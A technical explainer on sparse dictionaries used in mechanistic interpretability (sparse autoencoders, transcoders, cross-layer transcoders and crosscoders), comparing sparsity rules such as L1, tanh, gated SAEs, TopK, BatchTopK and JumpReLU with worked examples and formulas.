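# Sparsity penalties and activation functions from sparse autoencoders to transcoders and crosscoders

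## What each kind of dictionary is trained to do

A sparse dictionary is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation, and they train these dictionaries because the raw activations are hard to read. The four main kinds are sparse autoencoders (SAEs), per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and crosscoders. All of them need a rule that keeps the coefficients of most directions at zero on any given input, and researchers have revised that rule several times since 2023.

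The activations come from a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through a series of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output back to the residual stream. A dictionary is trained on vectors from one or more points in the transformer.

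### Why researchers look for sparse directions

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so any more concepts than that must overlap, and a readout along one concept's direction also picks up part of the concepts that overlap with it. This does little harm if only a few concepts are present at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, two concepts stored on a single line. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained, but a readout that also sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly when the concepts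 are rare enough. In a trained model nobody knows the concepts in advance, so a dictionary has to estimate their directions and strengths together, from activations alone.

### The common template

Every dictionary discussed here has an encoder, an activation function and one or more decoders. Write x for the vector that the dictionary reads, y for the vector that it should produce, n for their length and m for the number of units in the dictionary, with m much larger than n. Then

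$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad a = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

and training minimises

$$\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a).$$

Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Latent i has an encoder direction (row i of the encoder matrix), which detects it, and a decoder direction (column i of the decoder matrix), which it writes. The activation function σ turns the latent's pre-activation z<sub>i</sub> into its activation a<sub>i</sub>, which is zero for most latents on most tokens. Many papers call these units features, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the concept it may or may not match.

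The first term of the loss, the reconstruction error, does not limit how many latents fire, and a dictionary with thousands of active latents per token would explain very little. The sparsity rule limits them, either through a penalty S(a) in the loss or as part of the activation function σ. The L1 penalty, for example, adds the summed size of the activations to the loss, while TopK changes σ to keep the k largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold in σ and is normally used with a penalty as well.

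Older dictionary-learning methods had no encoder and solved a separate optimisation problem for every vector. This does not scale to modern language models, whereas a trained encoder predicts the activations in a single pass (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### Sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders

An SAE reconstructs its own input, so y = x:

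$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

The vector x can come from any one site in the model. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. An SAE describes the content of a vector at its site, but not the computation that produced it.

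A per-layer transcoder addresses the computation. It reads the input x<sup>ℓ</sup> of the MLP at layer ℓ and predicts that MLP's output y<sup>ℓ</sup>:

$$a^{\ell} = \sigma(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{enc}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell} + b_{dec}^{\ell}, \qquad \text{loss} = \|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a^{\ell})$$

As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, put it, the architecture is exactly that of an SAE and only the target differs. The change matters for tracing how one latent affects another. An SAE latent usually combines a great many neurons, so following its influence through an MLP means accounting for the nonlinearity of each one. A transcoder stands in for the whole MLP. The direct contribution of latent i in one layer to the pre-activation of latent j in a later layer, at the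 same token, is then

$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the decoder direction of the first latent and e<sub>j</sub> the encoder direction of the second. The dot product stays fixed after training, and only a<sub>i</sub> depends on the text.

Predicting an output is harder than copying an input. An SAE's target is its own input, so it only needs to find a sparse code for it. A transcoder must jointly learn which input directions determine which latents activate and which output directions those latents should write to. The harder task does not necessarily produce a worse dictionary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on MLPs that are sparse by construction, so the true directions are known. The transcoder scored better on every metric in every configuration tested, and its match to the true output directions was at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE's.

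### Cross-layer transcoders

A CLT places a set of latents at every layer and trains all of them together. A latent at layer ℓ reads the residual stream there, as in a per-layer transcoder, but it helps to predict the MLP outputs of layer ℓ and of every later layer. For a model with L layers, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it without bias terms:

$$a^{\ell} = \sigma(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a^1, \dots, a^L)$$

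The aim of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a shorter explanation. Models often repeat or amplify the same information over several layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at layer 1. They also warn that the CLT's causal structure no longer matches the model's, so it leaves out any real back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark latents in the intermediate layers.

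A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes a lot of compute to train. For a model with L layers, it has L encoder matrices and L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices, so a 36-layer model needs 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU.

### Crosscoders

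A crosscoder keeps one shared set of latents for several activation sites. Let s run over the sites. Each site has its own encoder and decoder matrices, and the encoder outputs add up before the activation function:

$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s} W_{enc}^{s}\,x^{s} + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{s} = W_{dec}^{s}\,a + b_{dec}^{s}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_{s} \|x^{s} - \hat{x}^{s}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

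In the full loss, S may also depend on the decoder weights, as in a CLT. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders and treats SAEs and transcoders as special cases of them. By that broad definition, a CLT is also a crosscoder. In common usage, though, "crosscoder" means a dictionary that reconstructs activations, while "CLT" means one that predicts MLP outputs.

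When the sites are layers of one model, the main choice is which layers a latent may read.

- An acausal crosscoder follows the equation above: each latent reads all the layers and reconstructs all of them. Later layers can therefore influence the reconstruction of earlier ones, which never happens in the model itself.
- In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues released crosscoders of this kind, each covering four layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

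In experiments on an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the weakly causal version needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the acausal one. In both versions, a latent counts as the same across layers because it fires on the same tokens, though its decoder direction can change from layer to layer.

When the sites are the same layer in two models, for example a base model and a fine-tuned copy, the equations stay as they are but the question changes. The researcher now wants to know which latents the models share and which belong to one of them. The models need not be the same width, since each has its own encoder and decoder; *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this to compare models of different designs. The usual test is the relative decoder norm of latent i, its decoder length in model A as a share of the total:

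$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means a latent is specific to model A, and a value near 0.5 means it is shared. Standard crosscoder training does not enforce this separation. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, researchers identify it by examining the dictionary after training.

### What changes between them

| Dictionary | Is the target also the input? | Decoder vectors per latent | Layers or sites that can share one sparsity budget |
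|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Yes | One | One |
| Per-layer transcoder | No | One | One |
| CLT | No | One for its own layer and one for each later layer | All layers |
| Crosscoder, acausal or over two models | Yes, at every site | One per site | All sites |
| Crosscoder, weakly causal | Only at the layer it reads | One for its own layer and one for each later layer covered | All layers covered |

A sparsity rule designed for SAEs does not have to handle these three differences. When the target is not the input, settings tuned for reconstructing the input may not work well. When a latent has several decoder vectors, a penalty has to combine their lengths. When layers share a budget of active latents, those latents have to be divided among the layers.

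### How researchers measure the result

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. For dictionaries that span layers, it matters whether the count is per layer or in total. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 10 latents per layer in a 36-layer model, or 360 per token.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean:

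$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|_2^2}$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. Zhuo and colleagues compute FVU for each layer and then average, which can hide a badly reconstructed layer. FVU also doesn't measure whether an error matters to the model's predictions. For SAEs, McDougall and colleagues therefore also report how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

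A dead latent is one that has stopped firing, but papers use different cut-offs to decide when a latent counts as dead. Zhuo and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 250 training steps, about 8.2 million tokens, while Barez and colleagues suggest an activation rate below 0.01% as one possible threshold. Percentages of dead latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

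The decoder norm is the length of a latent's decoder vector. The size of a latent's contribution to the output is its activation multiplied by this length, so the activation alone has no fixed scale.

An attribution graph maps how the model arrived at one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens and the reconstruction errors, and its edges are the direct linear effects of one node on another. The effects are linear because the method holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for that prompt. The error nodes are necessary because the dictionary doesn't reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts.

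Two scores summarise how much of a graph runs through latents and how much through error. Both start from absolute edge weights, scaled so that the weights into each node sum to 1.

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt's tokens through latents, without starting at an error node.
- The completeness score takes, for each node, the share of its direct input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most.

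The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score. In a chain of four steps where 10% of the input at each step comes from error, completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66. On an example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders scored almost the same on completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but 0.61 and 0.37 on replacement.

### Timeline

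Most of the sparsity rules appeared first in SAEs, and researchers carried them over to the other dictionaries later.

| Date | Development | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SAEs on language models | L1 penalty |
| June 2024 | TopK SAEs | The k largest pre-activations per token |
| June 2024 | First detailed study of per-layer transcoders | L1 penalty |
| July 2024 | JumpReLU SAEs | A learned threshold per latent, with an L0 penalty |
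| October 2024 | Crosscoders | L1 penalty weighted by decoder norms |
| December 2024 | BatchTopK SAEs | One TopK budget for a whole training batch |
| March 2025 | CLTs used for attribution graphs | JumpReLU with a tanh penalty |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, an open release of all four kinds (technical paper dated September 2025) | JumpReLU with a penalty around a target L0 |
| November 2026 | Cross-Layer TopK for CLTs | One TopK budget per token across all layers |

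## Penalising activation size: L1 and tanh

The first widely used recipe for SAEs on language models combined a ReLU encoder, a squared reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Few researchers would choose this recipe today, but most later sparsity rules correct a specific fault in it.

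### The 2023 recipe

Bricken and colleagues' SAE follows the common template, except that it also subtracts the decoder bias from the input:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the sum of the activations is their L1 norm. There was already some evidence that penalising this norm could find the right directions. In *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) built toy data from known features and recovered those features using a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

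Researchers ultimately want to limit the number of active latents, L0. Gradient descent cannot do this directly because the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. If an activation falls from 2 to 1.9, for example, the count stays the same, and it changes only when the activation reaches exactly zero. Searching for the sparsest code without gradients is no easier, since the exact problem is NP-hard.

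The L1 penalty gives every active latent the same gradient, λ, however small its activation. Training lowers all the activations a little, and the weakest ones reach zero. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) describe L1 as a convex relaxation of sparsity, a smoother substitute for counting the active latents.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also lowers the activations that survive. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and one latent is enough to derive it.

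Take a latent whose decoder direction d has length 1, and let z = d · x, the size of the input along that direction. An encoder that reads along d with no bias would produce z as its pre-activation. The part of x that is perpendicular to d adds a constant to the error, so the best activation a minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0.$$

The derivative is 2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at a = z − λ/2. If z is λ/2 or less, the loss only rises as a increases from zero, so the best choice is a = 0. Together,

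$$a = \max(z - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

This operation is known as soft thresholding. A ReLU encoder can carry it out with a bias of −λ/2, which both sets the level below which the latent stays off and reduces every activation above that level. Zhu and colleagues subtract λ instead of λ/2 because they put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error.

As an example, take four latents with mutually perpendicular decoders, two tokens and λ = 1:

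| Token | Pre-activations | Activations under L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

Three latents fire on the first token and one on the second, so L0 is 2. The total squared error is 1.39. Keeping the same four activations at full strength would give an error of 0.39, so shrinkage adds 1.00 to the error without reducing L0. Raising λ to 2 makes this worse, because the same four activations stay nonzero but each shrinks by 1 instead of 0.5.

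*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) measured the effect in Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model. The SAE reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations in the first five layers, and over 99% in the last. The paper's loss averages the squared error over the 512 elements of the vector but sums the L1 penalty, so the penalty subtracts 512λ/2 from every active latent, or about 0.5 with the paper's λ of 0.002. Values of λ from different papers are comparable only if their losses are scaled the same way.

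Length alone exaggerates the problem, though. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input on average even when it has no bias. They measured the bias separately, as the number γ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}/\gamma - x\|_2^2.$$

γ is 1 when no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, and below 1 when they are too small. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose, as the derivation predicts.

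Wright and Sharkey found that frequently firing latents needed more correction for shrinkage, with a correlation of 0.79 between log frequency and the rescaling each latent needed. The one-latent derivation doesn't explain this, because under it shrinkage doesn't depend on how often a latent fires.

One fix is to correct the activation sizes after training. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a scaling factor and trained it without a sparsity penalty. This cut the squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage the reconstructions did to the model's predictions (measured by perplexity). Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. They had to keep the encoder frozen because training it without the penalty made far more latents fire.

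### The scaling loophole

The L1 penalty's second fault is that it depends only on the activations, not on the decoder norms. Dividing every activation by 10 and making every decoder vector 10 times as long leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty by 90%. In the example above, the first token's penalty would drop from 10.5 to 1.05. Nothing stops training from continuing this rescaling until the penalty has almost no effect on which latents fire.

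There are two standard remedies.

- **Unit-norm decoders.** Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder vector at 1. At first they rescaled the vectors after each training step, but this conflicted with Adam, the optimiser, which kept using gradients for changes in length that the rescaling then undid. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder vector gave a small but real improvement in the loss.
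- **Decoder-norm weighting.** Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes, let the decoder lengths vary and changed the penalty to

$$\lambda \sum_i a_i\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

Under norm weighting, the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the vector to match doesn't lower the penalty. Anthropic's team believed this was its most important change since 2023. Norm weighting also gives activations a common scale, which they otherwise lack. After training, the team divides each decoder vector by its length and multiplies the matching encoder weights and bias by that length. This gives every decoder vector a length of 1 without changing the dictionary's predictions.

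In an SAE, fixing decoder vectors at length 1 or weighting the penalty by their length prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. The choice matters when a latent has several decoder vectors, as in a CLT or a crosscoder. Fixing each vector at length 1 would force the latent to write equally strongly to every layer or model, including those where it should write nothing. In a two-model crosscoder, every relative decoder norm would then be 0.5, so the usual test could not identify model-specific latents. Norm weighting lets the lengths vary and includes them in the penalty, but it requires a rule for combining them into one number, such as their sum or the norm of the concatenated vectors.

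Neither remedy removes shrinkage, which Anthropic still listed as an area for improvement. Nor does either one tell the researcher how many latents a given λ will leave active. Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 latents and norm weighting on two small models, with these results:

| Site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| MLP, four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
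| Residual stream, four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

The team had already scaled the activations so that λ would be comparable across models of different sizes. Even so, λ = 5 gave twice as many active latents at one site as at another. L1 can also predict L0 poorly at a single site. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

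### Gated SAEs: separating whether from how much

Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced shrinkage to the two jobs of the encoder, which has to detect whether a latent is present and estimate how strong it is. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but for the estimate the penalty is only a source of bias. Their Gated SAE therefore gives each job its own path:

$$\pi = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}, \qquad a_i = \mathbb{1}[\pi_i > 0]\;\text{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}\big)_i$$

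The gate π determines whether latent i fires, and the magnitude path determines how strongly. In the two-token example, a gate with a bias of −0.5 and a magnitude path with no bias would give (5, 4, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0), so the same latents would fire as under L1, but at full strength.

To save parameters, the two paths share their encoder directions and differ only in each latent's rescaling factor and bias. This sharing makes the encoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold per latent.

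The step function in the gate has no useful gradient, so the loss needs three terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}(a)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i) \;+\; \|x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\text{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

1. The ordinary reconstruction error trains the magnitude path and the decoder.
2. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's values.
3. An extra reconstruction error makes the gate's values useful for rebuilding the input. Without it, the gate would receive a gradient only from the penalty, and would learn to switch everything off. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values do not distort the real one.

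The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. To keep the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between L0 and fidelity at every site they tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. At many sites, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. Their γ was close to 1, which means the shrinkage was gone.

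Removing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement over an ordinary SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions and learned only new scales and offsets for the activations. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to a Gated SAE. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty had therefore affected the directions the dictionary learned as well as the size of its activations, which also helps to explain why rescaling after training recovered so little.

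Ordinary SAEs tend to have many very weak activations, which raise L0 without helping the reconstruction much. Pruning them might close part of the gap with gated SAEs. It is unclear whether gated latents are easier to interpret. In a blinded study of 342 latents, raters scored the gated ones 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the separation between gate and magnitude from gated sparse autoencoders and lets one latent represent two opposite concepts, one with positive activations and the other with negative activations.

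### The tanh penalty

Another way to avoid shrinkage is to keep a single encoder and change the shape of the penalty. The tanh penalty, in the form that Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* gives, is

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\, a_i\, \|d_i\|_2).$$

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The penalty for a strongly active latent is therefore close to λ, whatever its exact size, and the total is close to λ times the number of active latents. For one latent, the gradient with respect to its activation is

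$$\lambda\, c\, \|d_i\|_2 \left(1 - \tanh^2(c\, a_i\, \|d_i\|_2)\right).$$

Near zero this is about λc‖d<sub>i</sub>‖, the same as an L1 penalty with coefficient λc and norm weighting. For large activations it is practically zero. With c = 4, the value that Anthropic used, the change happens quickly:

| Activation × decoder norm | Penalty, as a share of λ | Gradient, as a share of its value at zero |
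|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The constant c sets the activation size at which the penalty levels off, roughly 1/c to 2/c. If c is very small, every activation stays on the straight part of the curve and the penalty behaves like L1. As c grows, the penalty approaches a true count of active latents, but only activations very close to zero still receive a gradient from it. The right value depends on the scale of the data. Anthropic used c = 4 with input vectors rescaled to an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries in each vector. Changing c also changes the penalty's gradient at zero, so λ has to change with it to keep the same pressure on weakly active latents.

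In the two-token example, with λ = 1 and c = 4, the lowest loss is at (5, 4, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0), to within rounding. However, the problem is no longer convex, so gradient descent may not find this minimum. Suppose a latent has z = 1.5 and is off. Turning it on fully would reduce its loss from 2.25 to about 1. But at zero, the reconstruction error contributes −3 to the slope of the loss and the penalty contributes +4, so a small increase in the activation raises the loss and the latent stays off. Under L1 with the same λ, the slope there would be −2 and the latent would turn on.

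In its first trial, described in Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between L0 and fidelity than L1, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret. Many fired very often, the most frequent on more than 10% of tokens. Varying both constants over a wide range did not help, and the team put the method aside.

One theory was that L1 helps by penalising strong activations. The simplest version of this theory predicts that a high enough tanh penalty would also eliminate the frequent latents, but it did not. Later results do show a similar pattern in other methods that do not penalise activation size. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, whose gate still has an L1 penalty. These latents were again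 less interpretable, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000.

By January 2025 Anthropic was using tanh again, now with norm weighting and a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU. It described this as a useful starting point and had not tested every choice separately. Ameisen and colleagues then applied the combination to CLTs, replacing the single decoder norm with the joint norm of all of a latent's decoder vectors. They found that it gave modestly lower reconstruction error than the alternatives at a given L0, but suspected that other combinations could do about as well, so the result is fairly weak evidence for tanh in particular.

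### What replaced the L1 penalty

For SAEs, the L1 results above are now mostly of historical interest. *Jumping Ahead* replaced the L1 penalty with a direct penalty on L0 and used a substitute gradient to train a threshold for each latent. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the resulting JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity tested. Each training step needed only one forward and backward pass.

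With a penalty on the exact count of active latents, researchers still have to find the right λ by trial and error. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, call this a major drawback of JumpReLU SAEs, because reaching a particular L0 can take a compute-intensive series of training runs. TopK and BatchTopK avoid this search by letting researchers set the number of active latents directly in the activation function.

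## Selecting the active latents directly: TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all decide in the activation function which latents fire, and all of them pass on the surviving pre-activations at full size. TopK ranks the latents on each token, BatchTopK ranks them across a whole training batch, and JumpReLU compares each latent with its own threshold. Here is what each rule does to the two tokens from the L1 example, with pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1):

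| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.39 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 | 9.14 |
| BatchTopK, budget of 4 for both tokens | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.39 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.39 |

L0 is 2 in every row. TopK has the largest error because it must keep two latents for each token, but the first token needs three and the second needs one. So it drops a value of 3 from the first token and keeps a value of 0.5 for the second. The example holds the encoder and decoder fixed, but in real training they adapt to the selection rule, and TopK does much better.

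### TopK

TopK dates from 2013, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to language models on a large scale. Their SAE is

$$a = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

The loss has no sparsity penalty, and L0 equals k. Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU to prevent negative activations, but this made no visible difference to training, since the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

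In the backward pass, each selected latent receives the ordinary gradient of the reconstruction error, and the others receive none. TopK does not estimate a gradient for the ranking itself. On token 1 above, the latent with pre-activation 3 would remove almost all of the remaining error, but no gradient raises it into the top two. A latent that rarely reaches the top k is rarely trained and may go dead, so TopK SAEs normally add an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

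Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. With 32,768 latents, TopK gave a lower reconstruction error than a ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and about the same error as a Gated SAE. At an L0 of 128, TopK's lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. The lead was also larger when measured by the damage to the model's predictions than by squared error.

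Gao and colleagues also tested whether simple token patterns could explain when a latent fires. The patterns' recall, the share of true activations they predicted, was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents at a similar L0. Their precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, was just over 0.9 times the ReLU figure. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK removes many weak, spurious activations. However, the patterns are very simple, so the test provides little evidence about latents that respond to more abstract concepts.

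"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation sizes that gave the best reconstruction. The ReLU activations tended to increase, as expected if the L1 penalty had made them too small. The TopK activations did not tend to move in either direction. Correcting the sizes closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so TopK must also choose better latents or learn better directions. Gated SAEs had likewise kept part of their advantage over ReLU SAEs after a correction for shrinkage.

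#### Changing k after training

A trained TopK SAE still works with a smaller k, but not with a much larger one. When Gao and colleagues raised k at test time, the error fell until k was slightly above its training value, then rose substantially. They interpret this as overfitting to k. During training, the latent ranked k + 1 on a given token doesn't contribute to the reconstruction, so training doesn't push its pre-activation toward a useful size on that token.

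Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains the same dictionary at two values of k at once:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k),$$

where 𝓛(k) is the reconstruction error with k active latents. The error then keeps falling as k rises at test time, at the cost of slightly worse reconstruction at the original k.

They also replaced TopK after training with a single fixed threshold for all latents, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Below the training L0, the threshold and TopK gave the same error. Above it, the threshold gave higher error, but training with Multi-TopK removed nearly all of the difference.

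The swap also works on older dictionaries. A ReLU SAE trained with a weak L1 penalty and then cut down with TopK or a threshold sometimes beat one trained to the same L0 with a stronger penalty. The weak penalty causes less shrinkage, and the cut removes the small activations it leaves behind.

The number of active latents is still fixed during training, which Gao and colleagues called probably suboptimal. They suggested constraining the average L0 instead.

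### BatchTopK

BatchTopK constrains the average. For a batch of B tokens and a dictionary of m latents, the forward pass during training is:

1. Compute the pre-activations of all B tokens and apply a ReLU.
2. Put all Bm values into a single list.
3. Keep the kB largest values and set the others to zero.
4. Decode each token from whatever it has left.

In BatchTopK, as in TopK, the loss has no sparsity penalty, the user sets k, and only the selected entries receive a gradient. A token can have more or fewer than k active latents, as long as the batch averages k per token.

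Bussmann and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens with k set to 16, 32 or 64. On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and harmed the models' predictions less. With BatchTopK, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information.

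BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU were mixed. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and did less damage to predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every k but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16. The JumpReLU SAEs may have been undertrained, since JumpReLU's developers had trained theirs on more tokens (8 billion).

Letting the number of active latents vary between tokens, as BatchTopK does, seems to improve reconstruction in some settings and make no difference in others. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B explained 68.1% of the variance with TopK and 68.0% with BatchTopK, both at k = 32.

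#### From batch selection to a fixed threshold

Batch selection makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. In the example, token 2, with pre-activations (2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), keeps one latent when batched with token 1. If it were batched with a weaker token, with pre-activations (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0), it would keep three (2, 0.5 and 0.3). This is tolerable in training, but anyone analysing a single prompt needs the same token in the same context to always give the same latents.

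Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold once training is over:

1. Run the trained SAE on a number of batches, with batch selection still switched on.
2. In each batch, record the smallest positive activation that survived.
3. Average these minimums to get a threshold θ.
4. From then on, keep every pre-activation above θ, whatever else is in the batch.

In symbols,

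$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{a_{ij}(X) : a_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big],$$

where a<sub>ij</sub>(X) is the activation of latent j on token i of batch X. In the two-token batch above, the smallest survivor is 2. If two more batches gave 1.4 and 1.1, the threshold would be 1.5. Real batches contain thousands of tokens, so their minimums vary much less than this.

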